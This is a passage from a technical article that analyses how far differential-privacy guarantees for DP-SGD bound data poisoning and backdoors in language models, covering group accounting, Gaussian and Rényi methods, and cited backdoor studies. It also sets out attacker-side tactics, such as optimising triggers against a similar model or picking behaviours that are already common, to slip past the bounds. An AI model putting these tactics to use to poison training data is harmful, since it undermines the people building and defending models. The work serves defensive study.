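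### Reruns and selection

Developers usually train several times, with different learning rates, clipping limits and batch sizes, and keep the model that scores best. The ε of a single run does not cover this whole procedure. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) note that returning the best of m runs can raise the privacy loss from ε to mε.

Suppose a run with ε = 1 produces a poor model 1% of the time on clean data and 2.72% of the time after one document has changed, an increase by a factor of exp(1). The best of three runs is poor only if all three are, which happens about one time in a million on clean data and 20 times in a million after the change, an increase by a factor of exp(3).

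The guarantee weakens much less if the number of runs in the search is random. Papernot and Steinke credit Liu and Talwar with showing that the whole search has a pure guarantee of 3ε if the number of runs follows a geometric distribution. Papernot and Steinke reduce this to 2ε with a different distribution. Even 2ε greatly weakens the limit on a group of poisoned documents, since it raises kε from 5 to 10 and the factor from 148 to about 22,000. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) finds that the general bound for such searches is not tight when the runs use DP-SGD, so the actual privacy loss may be lower.

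There is a simpler limit for a rare harmful behaviour. The selected model can be bad only if at least one of the m runs produced a bad model, so its chance of being bad is at most m times the limit for a single run. With 20 runs, a single-run limit of 3 in 10,000 becomes 0.6%. This limit holds for any selection rule, even one the attacker can influence. For example, the developer may score the models on text from the same web crawl, where poisoned files could favour a model that has learned the backdoor. The developer must count every run, including abandoned ones that could have been chosen, and p₀ must cover every setting tried.

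Some developers choose the settings with ordinary, non-private training and then train privately once. Papernot and Steinke show that the data can still influence the result through those settings. In their constructed example, adding eight outliers to a training set of 40 points changed the best value of a setting in a simple classifier. An attacker could likewise use poisoned data to influence the choice of settings. The final run still uses fresh noise, so the bound holds for whichever settings the developer picked. However, p₀ has to be the highest clean probability among all the settings that the poisoned data could have led the developer to choose.

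### Batches and accounting

The guarantee also depends on how the training program draws its batches. The usual calculation of ε for DP-SGD assumes that each example enters each batch independently with a small probability. Most programs instead shuffle the dataset and cut it into equal batches, which is faster, but the developers still report the ε for independent sampling.

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) shows how far the standard calculation can understate ε when batches are shuffled. With a noise level of σ = 0.5, one pass over the data in 10,000 steps and a δ of one in a million, the standard calculation gives an ε below 1.96, but the true value with shuffled batches is above 10.99. The allowed factor for a single poisoned document is then about 60,000 instead of 7.

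Shuffling places each example in exactly one batch per pass, and the batches have a fixed size. Noisy sums from batches without the altered example can therefore help an observer work out which batch contains it, which they can't do when batches are sampled independently. The calculation by Chua and colleagues assumes an observer who sees every noisy sum, but the finished model may reveal less.

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the effect in actual training by testing how well an adversary could tell whether one chosen record was in the data. For a small image classifier with a reported ε of 1 and batches of 100, they found an ε of at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, the estimate was 0.96, which is consistent with the reported value. Across their experiments, the estimated ε was up to four times the reported value with standard shuffling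 and up to ten times with two careless variants of shuffling.

An error of this size is worse for poisoning than for privacy because the exponent multiplies ε by k. With five poisoned documents and a reported ε of 1, kε is 5 and the limit is 3 in 10,000. If the true ε is 3.46, kε is 17.3 and the factor is over 30 million, so the bound no longer limits anything.

Independent sampling is hard to run at scale because it needs random access to the whole dataset and produces batches of varying size. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) reported no known case of independent sampling being used for private training on massive datasets. Annamalai and colleagues also point to earlier cases in which bugs in DP-SGD programs greatly weakened the protection. Audits can expose many such bugs, as well as batches that were sampled differently from what the privacy accounting assumes.

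## How quickly the guarantee weakens as k grows

The k-document bound grows partly because an attacker with more documents has more influence on the model, and partly because the calculation is loose. The chain argument uses only the training procedure's ε and δ, so it holds for any procedure with those values but is rarely exact for a particular one. An analyst who knows how the procedure samples data and adds noise can often prove a much smaller bound for the same training run.

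### What the mechanical conversion gives

Suppose training has ε = 0.4 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for one document. The table shows the factor that multiplies p₀ in the converted bound, and the bound's additive term. The last column shows the looser additive term k·exp(kε)·δ used in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017).

| k | Factor exp(kε) | Exact additive term | Looser additive term |
|---|---|---|---|
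| 1 | 1.5 | 0.0001% | 0.00015% |
| 10 | 55 | 0.011% | 0.055% |
| 20 | 2,981 | 0.61% | 6.0% |
| 30 | 163,000 | 33% | over 100% |
| 40 | 8.9 million | over 100% | over 100% |

The bound is vacuous for every behaviour from k = 27 with the looser term and from k = 33 with the exact term. At k = 30 the looser term is about 15 times the exact one, but both grow exponentially with k, so using the exact sum delays the point where the bound becomes vacuous by only six documents.

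### Trade-off functions

A pair (ε, δ) only summarizes the full privacy guarantee. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) describes the full guarantee by starting from a guessing problem. An observer receives one trained model and has to guess whether the training data was clean or contained the attacker's document. The observer can err by raising a false alarm about a clean model or by missing a poisoned one, and reducing the rate of false alarms generally increases the rate of misses.

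For each false-alarm rate α, the trade-off function f(α) gives the lowest miss rate that any observer can achieve. If training ignored its data, the observer could only guess at random, and f(α) would be 1 − α. The guarantee gets stronger as f(α) gets closer to 1 − α.

The curve also limits poisoning. Let the observer guess "poisoned" exactly when the model shows the unwanted behaviour. The false-alarm rate is then p₀ and the miss rate is 1 − p₁, where p₁ is the probability of the behaviour after one change. No observer can beat the curve, so 1 − p₁ is at least f(p₀), which means

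p₁ ≤ 1 − f(p₀).

For k changes, the analyst applies this rule k times, each time to the previous result. Dong and colleagues prove that the resulting curve is the best possible in general if the analyst knows only f.

The (ε, δ) definition corresponds to a curve made of straight lines. One line is the usual bound, and another is the same bound applied to the opposite event. Even under pure differential privacy, the step-by-step rule can give a tighter limit than the mechanical conversion because it can switch lines partway through the chain. For example, with ε = 0.1, k = 50 and p₀ = 1%, the mechanical conversion applied to the opposite event gives a limit of 99.3%. In the step-by-step calculation, the limit grows by a factor of exp(0.1) for 39 steps and reaches 49%. For the last 11 steps, the bound from the opposite event is tighter, and the final limit is 83%.

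For a behaviour that stays rare, the switch never happens and the limit remains exp(kε) · p₀. Some procedures reach this limit, so the exponential growth is not always an overestimate. One example is publishing a count with noise from a Laplace distribution, whose tails decay exponentially. Shifting the count by k multiplies the probability of a result far out in the tail by exactly exp(kε).

### Gaussian differential privacy

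DP-SGD adds noise from a bell curve, whose tails fall off faster. Dong and colleagues define a guarantee for such procedures with a single parameter, μ. A procedure is μ-Gaussian differentially private if telling two neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centred at 0 or one centred at μ, both with standard deviation 1.

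Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse operation, which turns a probability into a position on the curve. The trade-off function is then f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ). Putting it into the rule for one change gives

p₁ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + μ).

Each change can move the position to the right by at most μ, so k changes can move it by at most kμ. A procedure with parameter μ for one document therefore has parameter kμ for k documents, and

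pₖ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + kμ).

With μ = 0.1, it takes at least 48 documents to raise a behaviour's probability from one in a million (position −4.75) to 50% (position 0).

A procedure that satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 0.1 also satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = 0.4 and δ = 10⁻⁶, so the two methods can be compared on it. The table uses p₀ = 10⁻⁶, and its middle column includes both parts of the mechanical bound.

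| k | Mechanical conversion | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.016% | 0.009% |
| 20 | 0.90% | 0.30% |
| 30 | 49% | 4.0% |
| 40 | over 100% | 23% |
| 50 | over 100% | 60% |

The mechanical bound is less than twice the Gaussian bound with ten documents, but 12 times as large with 30. Choosing the most favourable (ε, δ) pair for k = 30 only lowers the mechanical figure from 49% to about 45%. The mechanical conversion is so loose at large k because it applies the same factor, here 1.49, at every step. Under the Gaussian formula, the largest factor one document can contribute falls as the probability rises, from 1.63 at one in a million to 1.30 at 1% and 1.08 at 50%.

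In the last row, the Gaussian formula allows 50 documents to make a one-in-a-million behaviour more likely than not. For a procedure that simply adds Gaussian noise to a sum, some datasets and events reach this limit exactly, so this much of the weakening can actually occur.

The formula also limits how far a wanted behaviour can fall, without a separate calculation for the opposite event. If a clean model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, ten poisoned documents at μ = 0.1 cannot lower the average refusal rate below 91%. The mechanical conversion guarantees only 45%.

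### A privacy guarantee and a poisoning bound need different pairs

Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline and μ = 3 basically non-private, since at μ = 3 an observer can keep both error rates at about 7%. In the example, 30 documents bring kμ to 3, so an observer might be able to tell with fair confidence that someone had tampered with the data. Even then, the guarantee limits sufficiently rare behaviours, and the attacker can't raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour above 4%.

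This matters when developers report a group guarantee as an ε for a fixed, tiny δ. At kμ = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is about 18.2. Multiplying a one-in-a-million probability by exp(18.2) gives about 80, which is useless as a limit on a probability. But the same curve contains the pair ε = 9.76 and δ = 2.2%. Multiplying the same one-in-a-million probability by exp(9.76) gives 1.7%, and adding δ gives the 4% from the formula.

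A δ of 2.2% is valid for bounding the probability of a single event, even though it is too large to be an acceptable privacy guarantee for the people in a dataset. An analyst studying poisoning should therefore consider the whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs and choose the one that gives the smallest bound for the p₀ in question.

### Counting the poisoned documents in a batch

DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise at every step, but its trade-off function is not exactly Gaussian because each step uses a random batch. The attacker's k documents rarely all appear in the same batch. If each enters independently with probability q, the number in the batch follows a binomial distribution. With k = 10 and q = 1/100, the chance that all ten appear is 1 in 10²⁰. A batch has no poisoned documents 90.4% of the time, one 9.1% of the time, and two or more 0.4% of the time.

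Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, builds an exact calculation on this count. With clipping at length C, j poisoned documents can shift the sum by at most j·C. The worst case is that all their gradients point in the same direction at full length. Measured in units of C along that direction, the two possibilities for one step are:

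- With clean data, the noisy sum follows a bell curve centred at 0 with standard deviation σ.
- With poisoned data, it follows a mixture of bell curves centred at 0, 1, 2, …, k. The weight of each is the binomial probability of that many poisoned documents in the batch.

Ganesh proves that, for every ε, no dataset or loss function can make a training step's outputs with and without the attacker's documents easier to tell apart than this pair of distributions. The proof holds even when the attacker's gradients depend on the current model, so it covers documents whose effect changes during training.

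The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of an observed result under the two datasets. Over several training steps the ratios multiply, so the losses add. A program computes the distribution of the loss for one step, then combines T copies of it to get the distribution for a full run of T steps. From this it can calculate the smallest δ for any ε. It repeats the calculation with the datasets swapped, because adding k documents and removing k documents can give different results.

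Ganesh compared the exact calculation with the mechanical conversion in TensorFlow Privacy, which used the looser additive term. The comparison used a standard image-classification setting with 2,000 steps, a sampling rate of 1/100 and δ = 10⁻⁶. At a noise level of σ = 1, TensorFlow Privacy returned an infinite ε for any group of nine or more.

That infinity was a numerical failure. To guarantee a δ of 10⁻⁶ for the group, the mechanical conversion needs a far smaller δ for a single example. If the single-example ε were 5, a group of nine would require a single-example δ of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷, which is too small for the software to handle reliably. The exact calculation works with the group from the start, so it doesn't need such a small δ.

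Ganesh also plotted k times the single-example ε at the same δ, as a lower limit on the true group value. The exact ε stayed close to this straight line even at values of about 50, while the ε from the mechanical conversion grew exponentially. The gap between the exact and converted values was largest for large groups and low noise.

The factor grows exponentially with k because ε grows linearly and is an exponent. At ε = 50 the factor is about 5 × 10²¹, so this pair alone gives no useful limit on any behaviour likely enough to worry about. The exact calculation avoids the rapid growth in δ but not the exponential factor. As in the Gaussian example, another pair from the same calculation may give a better limit on a particular behaviour.

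### How much exact accounting gains

The gain can be large over a long training run. Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues (2024) analyse sampling and group size together, much as Ganesh does, in *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification*. One of their tests has a noise level of 5, a sampling rate of 1/1,000 and a group of 16, with a target of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for the whole group. The mechanical conversion allows fewer than 100 training steps, while the joint analysis allows more than 1,000 with the same noise.

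For a single step with this much noise and such rare sampling, the mechanical conversion is close to the exact result. Over many steps, the conversion becomes much looser because small errors accumulate. Language models train for thousands of steps, so a one-step comparison would greatly understate the value of exact accounting for them.

Schuchardt and colleagues also cover an attacker who adds some documents and removes others, including one who overwrites honest documents. Both distributions being compared then become mixtures. The one for clean data is a mixture over how many of the removed documents a batch contains, and the one for poisoned data is a mixture over how many of the added documents it contains. Ganesh's calculation for independent sampling covers only groups that are entirely added or entirely removed.

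If the attacker has made k changes and the defender doesn't know how many were additions, there are k + 1 cases to check. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* computes a curve for each case and takes the worst result at each point. For 100 changes, this gives a strictly better guarantee than first merging all the cases into one set of (ε, δ) pairs. This takes more computation, and the amount grows with k.

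Even exact group accounting may understate the protection. Ganesh's calculation is tight for an observer who sees the model after every step, but most users see only the final model. Ganesh conjectures that hiding the intermediate models improves the guarantee little or not at all for neural networks in general. The known improvements rely on extra assumptions, such as a convex (bowl-shaped) loss function, that neural networks do not satisfy.

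### Rényi accounting

Many libraries for private training summarize the guarantee differently, using the Rényi divergence. To calculate it, the analyst takes the ratio between the probabilities of a result under the two datasets, raises it to a power α, called the order, averages it and takes a scaled logarithm. This gives a value τ for each order. The main advantage is that, at each order, the values for successive steps add up. At the end, the analyst converts the totals to an (ε, δ) pair, with some loss of precision.

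Under the older rule for groups, each doubling of the group's size triples the bound on privacy loss and halves the Rényi order. A group of 64 takes six doublings, so the bound grows by a factor of 729. In general, it grows roughly as k^1.58. The rule covers only powers of two, so a group of 33 has to count as 64. The rule also needs a starting order of at least 128 for a group of 64, whereas common libraries usually search orders from 2 to 100.

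Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms*, replace the doubling with a direct analysis based on the same binomial count. A batch with j poisoned examples has a cost of αj²/(2σ²). Writing Pr(j) for the probability of such a batch, the cost of one step is

τ = 1/(α − 1) · ln( Σ Pr(j) · exp((α − 1)αj²/(2σ²)) ), with j running from 0 to k.

This formula works for any group size and leaves the order unchanged. It improves on the older rule by a factor of about k^0.58 when the noise grows in proportion to k and the average batch has more than one altered example. In several practical settings, including neural network training, Jiang and colleagues could reduce the noise by more than a factor of ten while keeping the same group guarantee.

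The j² term in this formula is tight. Without sampling, every poisoned example is present at every step, so the bound on Rényi divergence for a group of k is αk²/(2σ²), and some datasets reach it. To keep this bound constant at a given order α, the developer must increase the noise in proportion to k.

A mistake in group accounting can also make the guarantee look too strong. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* corrects an earlier Rényi bound by Liu and colleagues, which treated a group of altered examples as if it could shift the sum by no more than a single example could. The corrected bound is conservative because it effectively treats any batch with at least one altered example as if it had all of them. With k = 10 and q = 1/100, it assumes a shift of ten clipping lengths in 9.6% of batches, although nearly all of those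 batches have only one altered example.

### The growth that remains

When the noise is large compared with the sampling rate, the exact calculation has a simple approximation. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* finds that one step of DP-SGD then behaves much like plain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/q, which corresponds to μ = q/σ. For Gaussian steps, the squares of the parameters add up, so T steps give about

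μ = q · √T / σ, and kμ = k · q · √T / σ for k documents.

A sampling rate of 1/100, a noise level of 5 and 2,500 steps give μ = 0.1, the value in the worked example. With 30 poisoned documents, a batch contains only k·q = 0.3 of them on average, but over 2,500 steps that is enough to bring kμ to 3. This formula is useful for planning but does not establish a guarantee, so a developer who wants one has to run the exact calculation.

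Under this approximation, a developer who wants to tolerate ten times as many poisoned documents at the same limit needs ten times as much noise, a tenth of the sampling rate or a hundredth of the steps. Each of these changes tends to make the model learn less. Adding honest data also helps, but slowly. Doubling the dataset, with the same batch size and number of passes, halves q and doubles T, so μ falls by a factor of √2 and the tolerable k rises by only 41%.

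A developer can also limit k directly when it is clear who wrote each document. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on emails from Enron. The median sender wrote two emails and the most prolific wrote 5,049. The researchers kept at most k emails from each sender and used Ganesh's accounting to choose the noise so that the guarantee covered all of a sender's emails together. An earlier version of their work used the mechanical conversion.

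A higher cap gives the model more text to learn from but requires more noise. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. At ε = 1 for each sender, it was 35.7 with a cap of two emails, 34.3 with five and 35.2 with ten. At ε = 8, a cap of ten gave the best result. Without any privacy, a cap of ten gave a perplexity of 19.5, so the noise raised perplexity substantially even with exact accounting.

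They also tested a version of DP-SGD that averages the gradients from each sender's emails and clips the average once. Each sender can then shift the sum by at most the clipping norm, however many emails they have written, so k counts senders instead of emails. An attacker who sends a thousand poisoned emails from one account has k = 1, but k rises to 1,000 if the attacker can spread them across a thousand accounts.

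## Behaviours a clean model almost never shows

Most backdoors plant a behaviour that clean models hardly ever show. For example, an attacker might want the model to answer in gibberish every time a prompt contains some random string. The k-document bound multiplies the clean probability p₀ by exp(kε), a factor that soon reaches the thousands. For a small, fixed k, the bound still limits behaviours whose p₀ is near zero, but it limits them very little if the attacker can keep adding documents.

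### A rarer behaviour has a lower ceiling

Under pure differential privacy, the ceiling after poisoning is exp(kε) · p₀. For a given k and ε, it falls in proportion to p₀.

| Clean probability | Ceiling at kε = 3 | Ceiling at kε = 10 | Ceiling at kε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% | over 100% | over 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 2.2% | over 100% |
| 1 in a trillion | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.05% |

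At kε = 10 the factor is about 22,000. The bound then places no limit on a behaviour with a clean probability of one in a thousand, but it caps a one-in-a-million behaviour at 2.2% and a one-in-a-trillion behaviour at about two in a hundred million.

Privacy researchers rely on the same effect. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) considers an attacker who knows every training example except one and tries to reconstruct that one from the model. If the attacker's best chance of guessing it without seeing the model is κ, then under pure differential privacy, seeing the model can raise that chance to at most exp(ε) · κ. Suppose the example is a list of 100 numbers, the attacker knows only that it lies in a ball of radius 1, and a guess within 0.5 counts as a success. Then κ is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and even with ε = 10 the attacker's chance is below 2 × 10⁻²⁶.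 In experiments on handwritten digits, differentially private training with a large ε stopped the paper's reconstruction attack while barely reducing accuracy.

Poisoning is less favourable to the defender than reconstruction. Reconstruction involves a single record, so the exponent is ε, and the attacker cannot make the missing record easier to guess. An attacker who poisons the data can raise the exponent by adding documents, and can choose which behaviour to plant.

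The bound also permits a large relative rise, about 22,000-fold at kε = 10. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain. Suppose users send a billion prompts containing the trigger. With clean training, a one-in-a-trillion behaviour would occur 0.001 times on average. At kε = 10, the bound allows an average of 22 occurrences. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each one does.

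### How little rarity buys

The bound becomes vacuous once exp(kε) · p₀ reaches 1. Taking logarithms gives the number of documents at which this happens:

k = ln(1/p₀)/ε, rounded up.

| Clean probability | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 70 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 in a million | 139 | 14 | 7 |
| 1 in a trillion | 277 | 28 | 14 |

The behaviour in the last row is a billion times rarer than the one in the first, but an attacker needs only about four times as many documents to make the bound vacuous. At ε = 1, an attacker with 28 documents faces no useful limit on a behaviour that clean models show once in a trillion answers. Halving ε doubles the number of documents needed in every row. With ε fixed, the number doubles only if the probability that a clean model shows the behaviour is squared.

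Statisticians know this relationship from work on robust estimation, which studies how well a procedure works when someone has corrupted part of the data. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, call it folklore that private estimators tolerate changes to a number of inputs up to roughly 1/ε. In the bound for rare behaviours, every further 1/ε documents multiply the ceiling on the behaviour's probability by e, so about 2.3/ε more documents offset each tenfold decrease in how often a clean model shows the behaviour.

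Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, show that a private procedure tolerates more altered records when bad outputs are rarer on clean data. They sort the procedure's possible outputs into good and bad, and write β for the probability of a bad one on clean data. With δ = 0, the probability of a bad output stays below some fixed power of β even after on the order of ln(1/β)/ε records are altered. Half the number of documents that would make the bound vacuous can raise the probability from β to at most √β. At ε = 1, seven documents can raise a probability of one in a million to at most about one in a thousand. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses the same relationship to prove limits on what efficient private algorithms can achieve.

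Georgiev and Hopkins reach an optimistic conclusion for basic statistical problems such as estimating a mean. The failure probability of an optimal private method can shrink exponentially as the dataset grows, and a method with this property can tolerate the corruption of a constant fraction of the data. A language model would benefit in the same way only if its misbehaviour were extraordinarily rare. For a model to tolerate the poisoning of 1% of a million documents at ε = 1, the probability p₀ that a clean model misbehaves would have to be below 10⁻⁴³⁴³.

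Under Gaussian noise, extra rarity adds even less protection. The tail of a bell curve falls off so fast that a probability of p₀ lies only about √(2 ln(1/p₀)) standard deviations from the centre. Each poisoned document can shift the position by at most μ standard deviations, so the number of documents k that can be tolerated grows with the square root of the logarithm. With μ = 0.1, an attacker needs at least 31 documents to raise a one-in-a-thousand behaviour to 50%, 48 for one in a million and 71 for one in a trillion. Squaring the clean probability from one in a million to one in a trillion raises the minimum by about half, whereas under pure differential privacy the minimum doubles. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* has the same square root in its limit for Gaussian noise.

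### The floor set by δ

When δ is above zero, the bound includes an additive term that does not depend on p₀. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this term is 1.3% for ten poisoned documents. An (ε, δ) guarantee alone therefore cannot rule out an attack that raises a behaviour's probability from exactly zero to 1.3%. Pure differential privacy rules out such an attack for any number of poisoned documents k, because its bound is a multiple of p₀ and is zero when p₀ is zero. Ma and colleagues note the same contrast for an attacker's expected cost.

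The additive term also limits how much rarity can help. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound becomes vacuous at these values of k:

| Clean probability | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 69 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 in a million | 115 | 14 | 7 |
| 1 in a trillion | 116 | 15 | 8 |
| 0 | 116 | 15 | 8 |

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a behaviour that never occurs after clean training has almost the same protection as one that occurs once in a million answers. Rarity stops helping once p₀, the clean model's probability of the behaviour, is well below δ/(exp(ε) − 1), which is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ here. For a one-in-a-trillion behaviour to keep the benefit of its rarity, a developer would need a δ of around one in a trillion or less. Georgiev and Hopkins face a more severe version of this problem because, to tolerate a constant fraction of corrupted records, they need a δ that is exponentially small in the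 size of the dataset, while privacy researchers usually let it shrink only polynomially.

Some training procedures do have such a floor. Suppose a developer splits the documents into N parts, trains one model on each part and deploys one of the models at random. If each of the attacker's R changes affects one part, the chance of deploying an affected model is at most R/N. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* proves a guarantee of this form for Deep Partition Aggregation, a method that trains separate models on separate parts of the data. With 100 parts, five poisoned documents could raise the probability of a behaviour from zero to 5% if one document is enough to control the model trained on its part. The floor rises by only one percentage point per document, so 50 documents could raise the probability to at most 50%.

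For DP-SGD, the floor comes mostly from summarising the guarantee as a single (ε, δ) pair. In the earlier example with μ = 0.1, that pair gives an additive term of 33% for 30 poisoned documents. The Gaussian formula limits a behaviour with a clean probability of one in a trillion to about 0.003%, and keeps a behaviour with a clean probability of zero at zero. Gaussian noise gives every possible training result some probability under both datasets, so poisoning cannot create a result that was impossible before. The exact calculation for random batches also keeps a probability of zero at zero.

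A probability of exactly zero is unusual, because a language model that samples from its full distribution gives every text some probability. The floor matters most to outsiders, who often know only the (ε, δ) pair that a developer has published and so cannot use the rest of the trade-off function to get a tighter limit.

### Measuring a probability close to zero

All these limits require a value for p₀. Measuring p₀ directly requires the clean dataset, and a developer who had that dataset would train on it instead. The developer also needs to know the trigger, because the test prompts must contain it.

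In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The data included simulated chats in which a user's message contained a trigger and the assistant replied with random characters. After further training as chatbots, the poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Without the trigger, they produced no more gibberish than clean models. Zhang and colleagues warn that standard tests might miss such a backdoor if the tester doesn't know the trigger.

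Suppose the developer has a trusted dataset and the right trigger, trains n models independently and never sees the behaviour. If p₀, the probability that a clean model shows the behaviour, were 3/n, the chance of never seeing it would be (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident only that p₀ is below about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that p₀ is below one in a million would take about three million training runs without the behaviour appearing.

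*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* gives an example at a stricter confidence level, in which an event that never occurs in 500 runs could still have a probability as high as 1.1%. Under the 95% rule the limit would be 0.6%, and at ε = 1 the bound would become vacuous with six poisoned documents. With ten times as many training runs, it would become vacuous with eight. More measurement is therefore a very inefficient way to gain tolerance, because the number of poisoned documents that can be tolerated grows only with the logarithm of the number of runs.

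Sampling many answers from each model does not remove this limit, because p₀ is an average over training runs. A developer can calculate the exact probability that a model writes a specified text by multiplying the token probabilities. But if one clean run in a thousand produces a model that always writes the text, then p₀ is at least 0.1%, however small the calculated probability is in 20 ordinary models. Without an assumption about how similar clean models are, exact calculations for n models still support only an upper limit on p₀ of about 3/n.

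The certificates in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* have the same practical difficulty. Certifying DP-SGD requires training many models to estimate the probabilities used in the calculation, which the paper lists as a limitation. Developers can train these models in advance and in parallel, which is manageable for small image classifiers, but training a large language model millions of times is not feasible.

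### Rare behaviour within one model

Better methods exist for estimating rare behaviour in a single model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) set out the problem that Parulekar and Liu study, which is to estimate how often a model that always writes its most likely next token will write a particular token on inputs drawn at random from some distribution. In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, the true probabilities lie between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which is too low to estimate by plain sampling.

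One family of methods estimates the probability of a rare token by searching for inputs that produce it, then correcting for having sampled those inputs more often than they normally occur. For the rarest tokens, these methods often find no such input and give an estimate of zero. Another method recombines parts of the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) as if the parts were independent. It avoids zeros but tends to overestimate rare events. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, generates new ones around them and repeats this with a higher threshold. Six steps with a probability of one in ten each would give an estimate of one in a million.

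For a poisoning bound, it matters whether an estimate is too high or too low. Under pure differential privacy, an estimate of zero gives a ceiling of zero for any number of poisoned documents, which would be dangerous if the true probability were one in a million. Parulekar and Liu recommend choosing an estimator to suit its use, and suggest that a method that overestimates may be better for auditing catastrophic risks. Their experiments used small transformers with one, two and four layers.

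In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that a model responds to each query with the unwanted behaviour. They find that the highest probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set. This lets them forecast risks, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. A developer who tests 10,000 queries might therefore learn something about the risks across ten million.

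Both approaches give results for one model on one distribution of inputs. They do not show how other training runs would turn out, and they may miss a trigger that almost never occurs in that distribution.

A behaviour's absence from one clean model's output also doesn't show how rare it is. *AlignPoison* (2026) attacks a recommender system that generates codes for products. In one example, the clean model's top 50 recommendations for a triggered input did not include the attacker's product, a metal clamp. After the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the data, the clamp ranked first for the same input. Its absence from the clean model's top 50 is consistent with a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion. Under pure differential privacy at ε = 1, the bound would become vacuous at 7 documents if the clean probability were one in a thousand, and at 21 if it were one in a billion.

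### When a tiny p₀ is a reasonable assumption

Because measurement supports so little, a very small p₀ is nearly always an assumption, though it can be a good one. Suppose the attacker picks a trigger of ten random letters. There are about 140 trillion such strings, and the honest documents were written without knowledge of the attacker's choice. A clean model is therefore not trained to treat this string differently from the others, so the clean probability for a randomly chosen trigger equals the average over all such strings.

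The developer can estimate that average without knowing the trigger by inserting other random strings into ordinary prompts. If models trained on trusted data answer normally with every string, a clean training run would produce a behaviour tied to the attacker's particular string only by a remarkable coincidence. The developer still has to assume that other clean runs are similar and that the trusted data resembles the honest part of the real dataset, but these assumptions are much weaker than simply assuming that p₀ is one in a trillion.

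The argument fails if the attacker doesn't choose the string at random. An attacker can train a similar model, try thousands of strings and keep the one that already makes that model most likely to misbehave. Ordinary words such as "legacy harbour build" make this easier, because a clean model may already react to them.

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) argues that a model trained without a copyrighted work would reproduce it only by chance, with a probability that usually shrinks exponentially with the work's length.

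The number of poisoned documents a developer can tolerate can grow in proportion to the length of the planted text. Suppose the attacker wants an exact passage of 50 tokens, and clean models give each token a probability of one in ten given the tokens before it. The whole passage then has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Under pure differential privacy at ε = 1, the bound stays below 100% until there are 116 poisoned documents. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the (ε, δ) bound exceeds 100% at 15 documents, however unlikely the passage is, so the developer would need the full trade-off function to benefit from the passage's length.

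As Vyas and colleagues note, the argument fails when the prompt already contains the text, so it does not help against a trigger that includes much of the harmful answer.

Attackers often don't need exact wording. There are many ways to write a program without a security check, and their probabilities add up. A clean assistant may write each particular insecure program less than once in a trillion answers and still write some insecure program once in a thousand. The length argument therefore applies to a slogan, a web address or a fixed command, but barely applies to insecure code, bad advice or a hostile tone.

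### Behaviours that are already common

An attacker can avoid the bound's strongest limits by choosing a behaviour that clean models already show fairly often. Suppose an assistant recommends a certain brand of printer in 5% of relevant answers. At kε = 3, the usual bound multiplies 5% by e³, or about 20.1, which gives just over 100% and so rules nothing out. Applying the bound to the answers that don't recommend the brand gives a limit of about 95%, which is hardly better. An attacker can reach kε = 3 with three documents at ε = 1, or 30 at ε = 0.1. The printer company might be content with a rise from 5% to 10%, which the bound allows with a single document at ε = 1.

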